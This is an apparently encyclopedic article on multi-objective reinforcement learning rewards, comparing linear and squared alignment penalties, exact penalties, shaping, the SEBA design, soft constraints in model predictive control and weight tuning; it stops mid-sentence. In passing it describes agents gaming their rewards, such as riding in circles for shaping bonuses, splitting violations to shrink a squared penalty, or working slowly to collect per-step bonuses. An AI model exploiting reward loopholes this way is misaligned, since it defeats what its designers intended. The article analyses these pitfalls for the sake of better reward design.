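# Multi-objective reward functions with asymmetric penalties on alignment objectives

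## What a reward with performance and alignment terms is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that the designer writes. In a board game, the reward may only need to measure winning. Most tasks outside games can also cause harm, and a designer who cares about that harm includes two kinds of term in the reward. A *performance objective* measures how well the agent does the task and can usually grow without limit. An *alignment objective* measures harm, side effects or broken constraints. In many designs it is zero when none of these occur and negative otherwise. With an *asymmetric penalty*, alignment losses count differently from performance gains. For example, the reward may add the task score unchanged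 and subtract the square of each violation.

A delivery robot in an office building might earn one point for each parcel it brings to the right door and lose points for each thing it breaks on the way. If it drives faster, it delivers more parcels but breaks more things, so the penalty the designer sets for a breakage largely determines how the trained robot will drive.

### How an agent learns from reward

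The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot stands, what it carries and whether a vase blocks the corridor. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as rolling forward slowly, rolling forward fast or setting down a parcel. After each action the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process.

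The agent aims for a high *return*, the sum of its rewards over an episode (for the robot, one shift). The designer often makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ to the power *k*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a parcel ten steps away is worth about 0.35 times as much as a parcel now. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

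At the start the agent does not know which policy that is. A common approach is to learn a *Q-value* for each action in each state: an estimate of the return that will follow if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the update rule of Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind:

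$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward that followed and *s′* the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the value implied by the latest outcome and the agent's current estimate, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference added to the estimate. Suppose the robot valued an action at 2, received a reward of 1, and landed in a state whose best action it values at 3. With γ = 0.9, the outcome implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to 2 + 0.1 × (3.7 − 2) = 2.17.

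Q-learning is certain to reach the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and stores each value separately. This means the agent must also try harmful actions. A robot with no prior knowledge learns the penalty for breaking a vase by breaking vases, which is one reason to train it in simulation.

### One number per objective

A designer can track parcels and breakages separately by giving the agent a *vector reward*, a list with one number per objective. Delivering a parcel yields (1, 0), and knocking over a vase yields (0, −1). The agent can then learn a separate Q-value for each objective. Choosing an action still requires a ranking, and the usual way to get one is to apply a *utility function* to each objective's value and combine the results. In the simplest version, the utility function leaves the values unchanged and they are combined in a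 *weighted sum*. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the weights in such a sum as a person's preferences, so two people with the same objectives but different weights can want different policies.

Imagine three policies for the robot, with these totals for a typical shift:

| Policy | Parcels | Breakages | Score, each breakage costs 1 | Score, each breakage costs 3 | Score, minus half the square of breakages |
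|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brisk | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Reckless | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Each of the three policies is *Pareto optimal* among them, meaning that neither of the others improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another. The *penalty weight*, the number that multiplies the penalty, determines which policy earns the highest reward. The reckless policy does at a weight of 1, and the careful one does at 3.

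The brisk policy never wins under a weighted sum. It beats the careful policy only if the weight is below 1.5, and the reckless policy only if the weight is above 2.5. Mannion and colleagues describe the general limitation: fixed weights can find only the policies on the convex, outward-bulging parts of the trade-off curve. With a curved utility function the designer can reach the others, as the last column shows. (Alternating careful and reckless shifts would average ten parcels and two breakages, which looks better than the brisk policy. But every second shift would then end with four broken objects, and a designer who minds bad shifts more than bad averages has reason to refuse the bargain.)

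### Asymmetry of type, curvature and direction

People use "asymmetric" for three different properties of a reward, and a single design can have any mixture of them.

In an asymmetry of type, the two objectives have different ranges. The robot can always deliver one more parcel, but it can't do better than zero breakages, so a shift without breakages avoids a penalty and earns no alignment reward. This asymmetry alone gives weak protection. If each breakage subtracts three points, four extra parcels outweigh it, and since the number of parcels has no limit, a fast enough robot can offset any number of breakages.

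Asymmetry of curvature concerns how the penalty grows with the number of breakages. Under a linear penalty, the fourth breakage adds as much as the first. If the designer squares the count, the total penalty runs 1, 4, 9, 16, so the fourth breakage adds seven times as much as the first. Parcels still earn one point each, so they can make up for a few breakages, but the penalty soon exceeds what any realistic number of parcels could earn.

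A penalty can also apply in one direction or both, depending on whether the designer has a limit or a target in mind. If the building has a speed limit of one metre per second, a one-sided penalty applies only to speed above that limit. If the robot carries a chilled box that should stay at four degrees, both warming and freezing do harm, so a designer would normally penalise deviation either way. A one-sided penalty on warming alone would not discourage the robot from freezing the contents.

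### Shaping, and penalties that are meant to change behaviour

Designers also add terms to a reward to make learning faster. A robot that earns a point only at the door may wander for a long time before it gets there, so the designer adds small rewards along the way. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. People also use the phrase loosely for any added term, including alignment penalties, which hides an important difference in purpose.

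Hints can go wrong. Mannion and colleagues recount a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal and added shaping rewards to help it along. The agent found that it could collect more by riding in circles than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe from this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and pays the discounted change in potential at each step:

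$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the robot, the potential might be minus the distance to the next door in metres. Leaving discounting aside, a metre gained earns a point, a metre lost costs one, and a lap of the corridor nets zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why this works in general. Added up over an episode of *T* steps, the shaping rewards collapse, because each intermediate potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus:

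$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Mannion and colleagues proved that, with vector rewards, potential-based shaping of each objective leaves the set of Pareto optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other form of added reward preserves optimal policies in every environment, though another form may do so in a particular one.

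The guarantee covers only which policies are best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit.

An alignment penalty, by contrast, is meant to change which policy is best. The designer adds it because the best policy for parcels alone is reckless. A potential-based term cannot make this change. Suppose the designer set the potential to minus the number of things broken so far. The robot would lose a point as soon as it broke a vase, but it would get the point back at the end of the shift, when the potential has to return to zero. The total penalty for breakages would be zero, so the reckless policy would still be best.

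An effective penalty therefore gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so the designer has to check what else it changes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about rewards written by a language model, some of which penalised an agent for stagnating. These rewards lack the potential-based form, so they may change which policy is best. The paper also warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes. For example, a robot given a small reward for each second without a breakage could collect more by working slowly. This is a practical argument for alignment terms that are never positive.

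### One reward number or several

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs a vector reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a single scalar reward (one number) in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. They argued that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with attitudes to risk and trade-offs over time. Their best example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance influence against territory in Go, although nobody had given it an objective for either.

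Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums miss some good trade-offs, such as the brisk policy above. They also argued that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the total has no basis for adapting. If the building fills up with glassware, the office manager can increase the penalty for a breakage, and a robot with separate estimates for parcels and breakages does not have to start again. They argued that separate estimates help with oversight too. After an accident, an investigator can use them to see what the agent gave up and for what. The agent can also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and hand the decision to a person.

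Vamplew and colleagues also argued from safety. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns one point per round pebble and learns ever more impressive skills to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compared it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. This argument is weaker than their others, because the pebble agent's reward simply lacks a term for harm, and a designer could add one and still give the agent a single number.

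Theoretical work has since narrowed the disagreement. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for one scalar reward to express them. Some goals with hard constraints fail those conditions. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that a scalar reward can represent several drives if a fixed formula combines them. The problem arises when one drive is a requirement to meet, such as keeping risk within a budget while gathering food.

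For rewards that combine performance and alignment, then, the practical arguments matter most. Any agent that has to act ends up ranking its options somehow, so it eventually has to combine the objectives. The designer chooses how late this happens and how visible the separate objectives remain until then. Language model training illustrates the drawback of combining them early. The standard way of training on human preferences reduces people's comparisons of answers to one score, which, *LEMUR* (2026) notes, can conflate distinct criteria. The robot would have the same problem if customers rated each delivery from one to five stars, because a two-star rating might mean the parcel was late or smashed.

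### The hidden performance measure

Suppose two designers train the robot, one with a penalty weight of 1 and the other with a weight of 3. The first robot drives recklessly and scores 10 on its own reward function, while the second drives carefully and scores 6 on its own. We can't tell from these scores which design is better, because the two reward functions are different. The first designer could multiply every reward by 100 and report a score of 1,000 without changing how the robot drives.

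In shaping, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the researcher can simply train the agent on the reward with the hints added and evaluate it on the original reward. This doesn't work for alignment penalties, because the original reward counts only parcels and the reckless robot always scores higher on it. Researchers therefore need to evaluate the agent on a *hidden performance measure*, a score that reflects what the designer wants and is never shown to the agent. This measure can include things that the agent's reward leaves out. For example, the robot's sensors may miss a vase that topples after the robot has passed, but the person who reviews the building afterwards counts it. Researchers can then use a gap between the reward and the hidden measure to identify a policy that earns a high reward while behaving badly.

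The measure is informative because the agent isn't trained on it. Once an agent learns from a score, a high value may mean only that the agent has found a way to raise it, as the bicycle rider did. The researcher still has to decide how many parcels a vase is worth in the measure. If this hidden score squares the breakages, a design that squares them in training has an advantage, and anyone comparing penalty shapes has to account for that.

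## Linear and squared penalties compared

A *linear penalty* is proportional to the size of a violation, and a *squared penalty* is proportional to its square. The squared penalty grows faster, so it is stricter for large violations, but it is so lenient for small ones that the best policy will usually commit some small violations, however large the penalty's weight. A linear penalty can stop violations completely, but if its weight is slightly too low, it may not restrain the policy at all.

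### What each shape makes optimal

Let *v* be the number of kilometres per hour by which the delivery robot exceeds the building's speed limit, anywhere from 0 to 10. Suppose each extra kilometre per hour earns 2 units of performance. Under a linear penalty of weight *w*, the net reward from speeding is

$$2v - wv = (2-w)\,v$$

With a weight of 1, the net reward is *v*, which is highest at *v* = 10. With a weight of 3, it is −*v*, which is highest at *v* = 0. With a weight of exactly 2, every speed earns the same net reward. No weight makes a moderate excess the single best choice.

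Under a squared penalty of weight μ, the net reward is 2*v* − μ*v*², which peaks where its slope is zero:

$$2 - 2\mu v = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{1}{\mu}$$

A weight of 1 gives *v* = 1, a weight of 10 gives 0.1, and a weight of 100 gives 0.01. The excess shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. Below a weight of 0.1, the formula gives more than 10, so the robot drives as fast as it can.

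The two penalties differ in how much they grow with a small increase in speed. The linear penalty grows by *w* per unit at any speed. The squared penalty grows by 2μ*v* per unit, which is zero when the robot is exactly at the limit. A small increase from there gains the robot 2 per unit and adds almost no penalty, so going slightly over the limit always increases the total reward.

Constant gains make the linear penalty look more abrupt than it often is. Suppose instead that speeding earns 4 ln(1+*v*), so each extra unit of speed helps less than the one before. The slope of this gain is 4/(1+*v*), and under a linear penalty the robot speeds up until the slope falls to *w*. A weight of 1 therefore gives *v* = 3, and a weight of 4 or more gives exactly 0. Under a squared penalty, the robot speeds up until 4/(1+*v*) equals the penalty's slope, 2μ*v*. With μ = 1, this happens at *v* = 1.

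| Weight | Linear, constant gain | Squared, constant gain | Linear, diminishing gain | Squared, diminishing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | any | 0.50 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

The entries are the best values of *v*. Comparing entries within a column makes more sense than comparing them across a row, because a weight per unit and a weight per squared unit are different quantities.

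The designer seldom knows in advance how much a violation will improve performance, and the gain from each violation may grow during training as the agent gets better at its task. Suppose the constant gain is 4 per unit, twice what the designer assumed. Under a linear penalty of weight 3, the best excess jumps from 0 to 10. Under a squared penalty of weight 1, it rises from 1 to 2. In general, the best excess under a squared penalty is the gain per unit divided by 2μ, so a moderate error about the gain produces a moderate error in behaviour. This is a strong argument for squaring, even though the squared penalty never quite enforces the limit.

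### When a finite weight is enough

In optimisation, a penalty is *exact* if, at some finite weight, the best solution to the penalised problem is also the best solution that respects the limit. The linear penalty is the standard example. In *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, Burke (1991) traces exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

The weight a linear penalty needs to enforce a limit depends on the limit's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the best achievable performance would rise if the designer loosened the limit slightly. For the robot, this rate is 2 with constant gains and 4 with diminishing gains. At these weights, the linear columns of the table reach zero or are about to. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the general theorem that, under standard conditions, the solution of the constrained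 problem is a local optimum of the linearly penalised problem for every weight above the largest multiplier. One sufficiently large weight can therefore enforce several limits at once.

A squared penalty is generally not exact at any finite weight. The chapter proves the weaker result that if the designer raises the weight without bound and finds the best solution at each weight, any point the solutions settle towards solves the constrained problem. For a large weight μ, the remaining violation is roughly the multiplier divided by 2μ, which matches both squared columns of the table, so the designer has to double the weight to halve the violation.

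One of the chapter's examples minimizes *x* + *y* on the circle *x*² + *y*² = 2, where the answer is (−1, −1). If the designer replaces the constraint with a penalty of half the squared violation, the minimum moves to about (−1.1, −1.1), outside the circle. With ten times that weight, it is at about (−1.01, −1.01). A linear penalty puts the minimum at exactly (−1, −1) for any weight above ½, which is the Lagrange multiplier in this problem.

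The theorem guarantees only a local optimum, which matters when gains accelerate. Suppose exceeding the speed limit by *v* earns a reward of *v*², where *v* can be at most 10. The multiplier is zero because the first small excess gains almost nothing, so any positive linear weight makes staying at the limit a local optimum. But with a weight of 3, driving at *v* = 10 earns 100 and incurs a penalty of only 30. The linear weight must exceed 10 to make staying at the limit the best choice overall, and no linear weight would be large enough if *v* had no upper bound. A squared penalty with any weight above 1 stops the speeding completely. The usual ranking of the two penalties therefore assumes that the gain from each additional unit of violation is constant or falling.

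A finite linear weight can also fail to exist for the opposite reason, that the first tiny violation improves performance too much. Burke shows that a finite exact weight exists if and only if the problem is *calm*, which roughly means that loosening the limit by a small amount improves performance by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. A gain of √*v* from a violation of size *v* breaks this condition because its slope at zero is infinite. Under a linear penalty with weight *w*, the optimal violation is then 1/(4*w*²), which is 0.25 at a weight of 1 and 0.01 at a weight of 5.

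### The kink

The speeding penalty is a *rectified penalty*, meaning it is zero while the robot respects the limit and grows only beyond it. With a linear shape, its slope jumps from 0 to *w* at the limit. This kink makes the penalty exact because the penalty for any step over the limit immediately exceeds the gain.

Kinks cause trouble for algorithms that improve a solution by following the slope. Suppose the gain is 2 per unit and the linear weight is 3. The net reward then rises at a rate of 2 below the limit and falls at a rate of 1 above it. An algorithm that changes the speed by 0.1 times the slope will add 0.2 below the limit and subtract 0.1 above it, so it keeps crossing the limit unless it shortens its steps. Under a squared penalty of weight 1, the slope falls gradually to zero at *v* = 1 and the algorithm settles there. Burke notes that using exact penalties in algorithms was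 still controversial in 1991, and attributes the controversy to the kink. Some researchers have constructed exact penalties without a kink, but these are more complicated than a weight times a violation.

The squared penalty loses much of this advantage when the designer raises its weight to get close to the limit. With the same step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − 0.2μ. This factor is 0.8 at a weight of 1, so the algorithm converges. It is −1 at a weight of 10, so the speed oscillates forever, and −19 at a weight of 100, so the error grows with every step. Reducing the excess to 0.01 requires a weight of 100, and the algorithm then needs a step size a hundred times smaller to bring the factor back to 0.8. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes the general problem of *ill conditioning*, in which the penalised objective becomes far steeper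 in some directions than in others as the weight grows, and many standard algorithms perform poorly on it.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, measured how the penalty weight affects training in reinforcement learning. They trained policies to visit as many different states as possible while keeping a safety cost below a limit, using a rectified squared penalty on any excess. In a small grid world, as the weight rose from 0.005 to 100, violations fell steadily and the number of training epochs until convergence rose from about 2,200 to about 10,000. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further slowed training but hardly changed the final policy.

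Wolf and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. To guarantee a violation below some tolerance, they need a weight proportional to one over the tolerance, and a number of training episodes that grows roughly with the sixth power of one over the tolerance. By that bound, halving the tolerance takes about 64 times as many episodes, although the grid-world results suggest that the bound is pessimistic. They also found the linear penalty easier to analyse when the objective or the constraint has kinks of its own.

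How much the kink matters depends on the learning method. Q-learning uses the reward as a number and never calculates the slope of the penalty, so a kink in a per-step penalty does it no harm. Wolf and colleagues apply their penalty to a policy's expected cost and follow the slope of the result, so a smooth penalty helps them.

### Concentrated and uncertain violations

The two penalties also differ in how they treat violations that add up to the same total. Suppose the robot makes two trips and can exceed the limit either by 10 on one trip and 0 on the other, or by 5 on both. Under a linear penalty of weight 1, the total penalty is 10 in both cases. Under a squared penalty of the same weight, it is 100 in the first case and 50 in the second. The squared penalty therefore favors policies that spread their violations out.

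Whether a penalty should be higher when harm is concentrated depends on the harm. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so one very fast trip may well be worse than two moderately fast ones. But replacing four vases costs the same whether the robot breaks them on one shift or on four. A designer who squares the number broken on each shift is claiming that breaking several on one shift is worse, perhaps because it disrupts the office or suggests that the robot is malfunctioning.

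A policy that can influence how the measure divides its violations can also make a squared penalty very small without reducing the total violation. A single violation of 10 has a squared penalty of 100. If the policy splits it into ten equal parts and the reward squares each part separately, the penalty falls to 10, and with a hundred parts it falls to 1. A linear penalty depends only on the total, so splitting doesn't change it.

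Something similar happens with chance. Compare a certain violation of 1 with a one-in-ten chance of a violation of 10. The expected linear penalty is 1 in both cases. The squared penalty is 1 for the certain violation and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the gamble, ten times as much. In general, the expected square of a random violation is

$$\mathbb{E}[v^2] = (\mathbb{E}[v])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

The violation in the gamble has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so its expected squared penalty is 1² + 9 = 10. Squaring therefore makes an agent that maximises expected reward averse to risk in its violations, even without a separate risk term. This holds if the designer squares each violation before averaging, whereas squaring the average gives a penalty of 1 again.

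### Units, fractions and whole numbers

A squared penalty is more sensitive than a linear one to the unit of measurement. Rescaling a measure by a factor *c* multiplies a linear penalty by *c* and a squared penalty by *c*². For example, an overshoot of 0.5 metres has a square of 0.25, but the same overshoot recorded as 50 centimetres has a square of 2,500. The change of unit multiplies the linear penalty by 100 and the squared penalty by 10,000.

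The designer can undo this by dividing the weight by *c*², but that is easy to forget. Suppose the robot's designer chose a squared weight of 1 for speeds in kilometres per hour, which gives an excess of 1. An engineer then installs a sensor that reports metres per second. Every reading is now 3.6 times smaller, and the penalty is about 13 times smaller. By the formula, the best excess is now about 13 kilometres per hour, so the robot drives at its maximum of 10. A linear penalty of weight 3 would also fail, because its effective weight would fall to 0.83, below the gain of 2. A linear weight of 8 would still be large enough, and it is easier to leave a safety margin for a factor of 3.6 than for a factor of 13.

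With equal weights, a squared penalty is smaller than a linear one for violations between 0 and 1, and larger for violations above 1. Squaring turns a violation of 0.5 into 0.25 and one of 0.1 into 0.01. Some measures only run from 0 to 1, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is harmful, or the error in a model's stated confidence. A designer who squares such a measure to be strict reduces every penalty between 0 and the maximum. The designer can avoid this by rescaling the measure so that a violation equals 1 at the point where the penalty should start to grow quickly.

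When violations come in whole units, a squared penalty can stop them completely. Suppose a robot gains 2 points from extra deliveries for each vase it breaks, and the squared penalty has a weight of 3. If violations were continuous, the robot would score highest by breaking a third of a vase. With whole vases, breaking none scores 0, breaking one scores 2 − 3 = −1, and breaking more scores even lower, so the robot breaks none. Since the square of 1 is 1, the penalty for the first vase is the same whether it is linear or squared, and any weight above 2 is enough.

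This result is limited when breakage is a matter of chance, because the robot can accept a small probability of breaking a vase even though it cannot break a third of one. If driving faster earns 2 points and breaks one vase on one shift in a hundred, the expected penalty is a hundredth of the weight, so the weight has to exceed 200 to stop the robot from driving faster.

### SEBA

*Squared error based alignment*, or SEBA, turns the squared penalty into a general design for combining objectives. Each performance objective counts linearly and each alignment objective counts as a negative square:

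$$R = \sum_i P_i - \sum_j A_j^2, \qquad A_j \le 0$$

Here each *P* is a performance score and each *A* an alignment score.

SEBA uses a linear term for performance objectives and a squared penalty for alignment objectives because their zero points differ. The zero of a performance score is often arbitrary. With a linear term, an improvement of 5 is worth the same whether the score rises from −50 to −45 or from 0 to 5. An alignment score has a natural zero, where no violation is occurring, so it makes sense to penalize larger distances from zero disproportionately.

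The designers illustrate the resulting trade-offs with a series of cases, which the following numbers reproduce. Performance and alignment both start at 0. If a policy raises performance to 9 and lets alignment fall to −2, the total is 9 − 2² = 5, so the agent prefers the change. If alignment falls to −3, the total is 9 − 3² = 0 and the agent is indifferent. If it falls to −4, the total is 9 − 4² = −7 and the agent avoids the change. A policy that keeps alignment at 0 but lets performance drop to −7 has the same total. The agent will accept a substantial loss of performance to avoid a serious violation, but it will still accept a slight violation for a good gain in performance.

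SEBA, like any squared penalty, is lenient near zero. This is deliberate, since its designers describe the alignment terms as soft constraints. If speeding earns 2 points per unit, the optimal excess under SEBA is 1. The basic form of SEBA also has no weights, so the units of each alignment score determine how much that score matters. Doubling the scale of one score quadruples its penalty.

Alignment scores must never exceed zero under SEBA, because squaring discards the sign. Suppose a robot receives −1 for dropping a bottle and +1 for picking it up again. SEBA subtracts 1 point for each of these rewards, so it penalises picking the bottle up as much as dropping it. The designers' gridworld tests broke this condition by rewarding changes of this kind, and SEBA did worse there than a plain sum. A designer should instead base the alignment score on the number of bottles currently on the floor.

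### Mixed penalties

Designers can also add a linear and a squared term. With a constant gain of 2 per unit, the net reward is 2*v* − *wv* − μ*v*², and the best excess is

$$v = \frac{2-w}{2\mu} \quad \text{if } w < 2, \qquad v = 0 \quad \text{if } w \ge 2$$

Only the linear term determines whether the limit holds exactly. The squared term restrains the excess if the linear weight is too low. With *w* = 1 and μ = 1, the best excess is 0.5, compared with 10 under the linear penalty alone. This combination suits a designer who has a rough estimate of the gain but doesn't trust it.

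Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use a mixture of this kind in reinforcement learning. Their linear term has a multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training, and they add a rectified squared term that responds at once when the policy breaks the limit. If *g* is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, the combined push back towards safety has an effective weight of

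$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha k\,\max(g,0)$$

where λ is the multiplier, α is a number between 0 and 1, and *k* is one over the squared steepness of the constraint. The factor *k* makes the correction weaker where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot, so that the policy doesn't overshoot. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the extra term leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged (in the sense of the standard first-order conditions for an optimum). This is what the simple example suggests: at a solution that respects the limit, the squared term and its slope are both zero, so it affects only the route that training takes.

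### Soft constraints in control engineering

Control engineers have worked with these choices for decades, mostly in *model predictive control*. A model predictive controller predicts how a system, such as a machine or chemical plant, will behave over the next several steps, finds the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first input and then repeats the calculation. The engineer can include limits, such as a maximum temperature, but a disturbance may push the system into a state from which no sequence of inputs satisfies every limit. The calculation then has no solution, and the system receives no new control signal. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, point out that this is itself a safety hazard.

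The usual remedy is a *soft constraint*, which the controller may break but is penalized for breaking. With an exact penalty, the controller breaks the constraint only when there is no alternative, as engineers would like. In *Fast Model Predictive Control with Soft Constraints*, Richards (2013) recounts a 1994 comparison in which de Oliveira and Biegler found that linear penalties on either the total violation or the largest single violation can avoid unnecessary violations.

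The threshold is hard to find because it depends on the multiplier, which the engineer doesn't know before solving the problem and which changes with the state of the plant. According to Wu and Braatz, *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) presents a way to calculate a lower bound for the weight by solving a sequence of linear optimisation problems. Wu and Braatz consider this too complicated for many applications, partly because the engineer must first specify a bounded region that contains the plant's possible states. They recommend tuning the weight like any other cost in the controller.

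Wu and Braatz also warn against using the same weight for every limit. A valve can't open past its maximum, whereas a temperature limit may tolerate a brief excess. With a single weight, the controller might meet the temperature limit by requesting an impossible valve position. Wu and Braatz therefore give physical limits larger weights, so that the controller exceeds the temperature limit first.

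Choosing the largest available weight doesn't solve the problem. In *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* (2003), Wills and Heath include a linear term in the cost to make the penalty exact. The penalty may not be exact if this term is too small, but they give an example in which making it large can do harm.

Engineers have a standard way around the kink. They add a *slack variable* *s*, require it to be at least zero and at least as large as the violation, and add *ws* to the cost. The cheapest permitted value of *s* is then exactly the rectified violation, so the problem has the same solution but no kink. The cost is an extra variable and extra constraints for the computer to handle. Richards tried a smooth substitute instead:

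$$\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\rho v}\right)$$

For large ρ, the smooth penalty is close to the rectified linear penalty, but it bends gradually at the limit. In simulations of a simple moving object with limits on its velocity and force, the controller with slack variables needed about ten iterations per decision. Its performance degraded badly at eight, and it failed to converge at seven or fewer. The controller with the smooth penalty still tracked its target and respected the limits well at five iterations. By Richards's rough comparison, it gave similar performance in a third of the computing time. Unlike the controller with slack variables, it is not guaranteed to break a limit only when it has to.

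Controllers use both squared and linear penalties, and the choice often seems to depend on the solver as much as on the harm a violation would cause. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) notes that engineers often use squared penalties for soft constraints. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) chooses them because they fit directly into a solver for sums of squares, whereas a linear penalty would need slack variables. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses linear penalties in a controller for industrial embedded computers, and *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) uses them in one that combines predictive control with reinforcement learning.

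This experience may not carry over to learned policies. The theory of exact penalties concerns the best solution of a known problem, while a reinforcement learning agent finds an approximate solution by trial and error. Even in control, exactness applies only to what the model predicts, and *GP--RL--MPC* warns that penalizing predicted violations does not guarantee that the real plant, with its disturbances, will stay within its limits.

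In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to run a simulated bioreactor, using a rectified squared penalty for exceeding limits. They warned that a policy ignores the limits if the penalty's weight is too small and becomes overcautious if it is too large. The overcaution probably arises because the outcomes of actions vary, so a policy can avoid heavily penalized excesses only by staying well inside the limits. Petsagkourakis and colleagues therefore tightened each limit by a safety margin, or *backoff*, and used simulated runs to adjust the margins until the original limits held with a chosen probability.

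A margin can also cancel the small excess that a squared penalty allows. If the robot's penalty starts 1/μ below the real speed limit, the best policy is to drive at exactly the limit. But the right margin is the gain per unit of speeding divided by 2μ, so the designer needs to know the gain, just as with an exact linear penalty.

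## Setting the weight of a penalty

The designer seldom knows how much performance a policy can gain from a violation, so any fixed penalty weight is partly a guess. The designer can instead state how much harm is acceptable and let the training algorithm adjust the weight until the policy stays within that limit. But the weight tends to swing too high and then too low, and the limit usually applies only to the average amount of harm.

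### How sensitive fixed weights are

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50 on Ant-Circle, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, the robot maximised its reward and accumulated massive costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward, so a designer who tried weights of 1, 10 and 100 would not have found a useful one.

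More recent experiments show a similarly narrow range. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports these success rates, in per cent, for four penalty weights on three simulated tasks:

| Weight | Maze | Scene | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 | 71.5 | 59.5 |
| 2.5 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

These penalties enforce constraints inside the learning algorithm and are unrelated to harm, but they show how quickly a large penalty can outweigh the task reward.

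A weight that works in one setting may fail in another. When Wolf and colleagues reduced the penalty for stepping into a hole in their grid world, they needed a larger weight to get similar behaviour. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks and gave them a fixed bonus for protecting critical servers. The agents chose a protective action in about 91% of steps in a network of 16 machines, but in the largest networks, of up to 61 machines, they behaved almost as if there were no bonus. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too sparse relative to the task reward.

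When a reward function has several penalties, the designer has to search over combinations of weights. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway, with one penalty for changing lanes and another for not keeping right. They sampled 50 random pairs of weights. The resulting policies were either fast with many violations or slow with few.

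### Stating a limit instead of a weight

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost functions to the usual states, actions and rewards, and sets a limit on each expected total cost. With a single cost, the problem is

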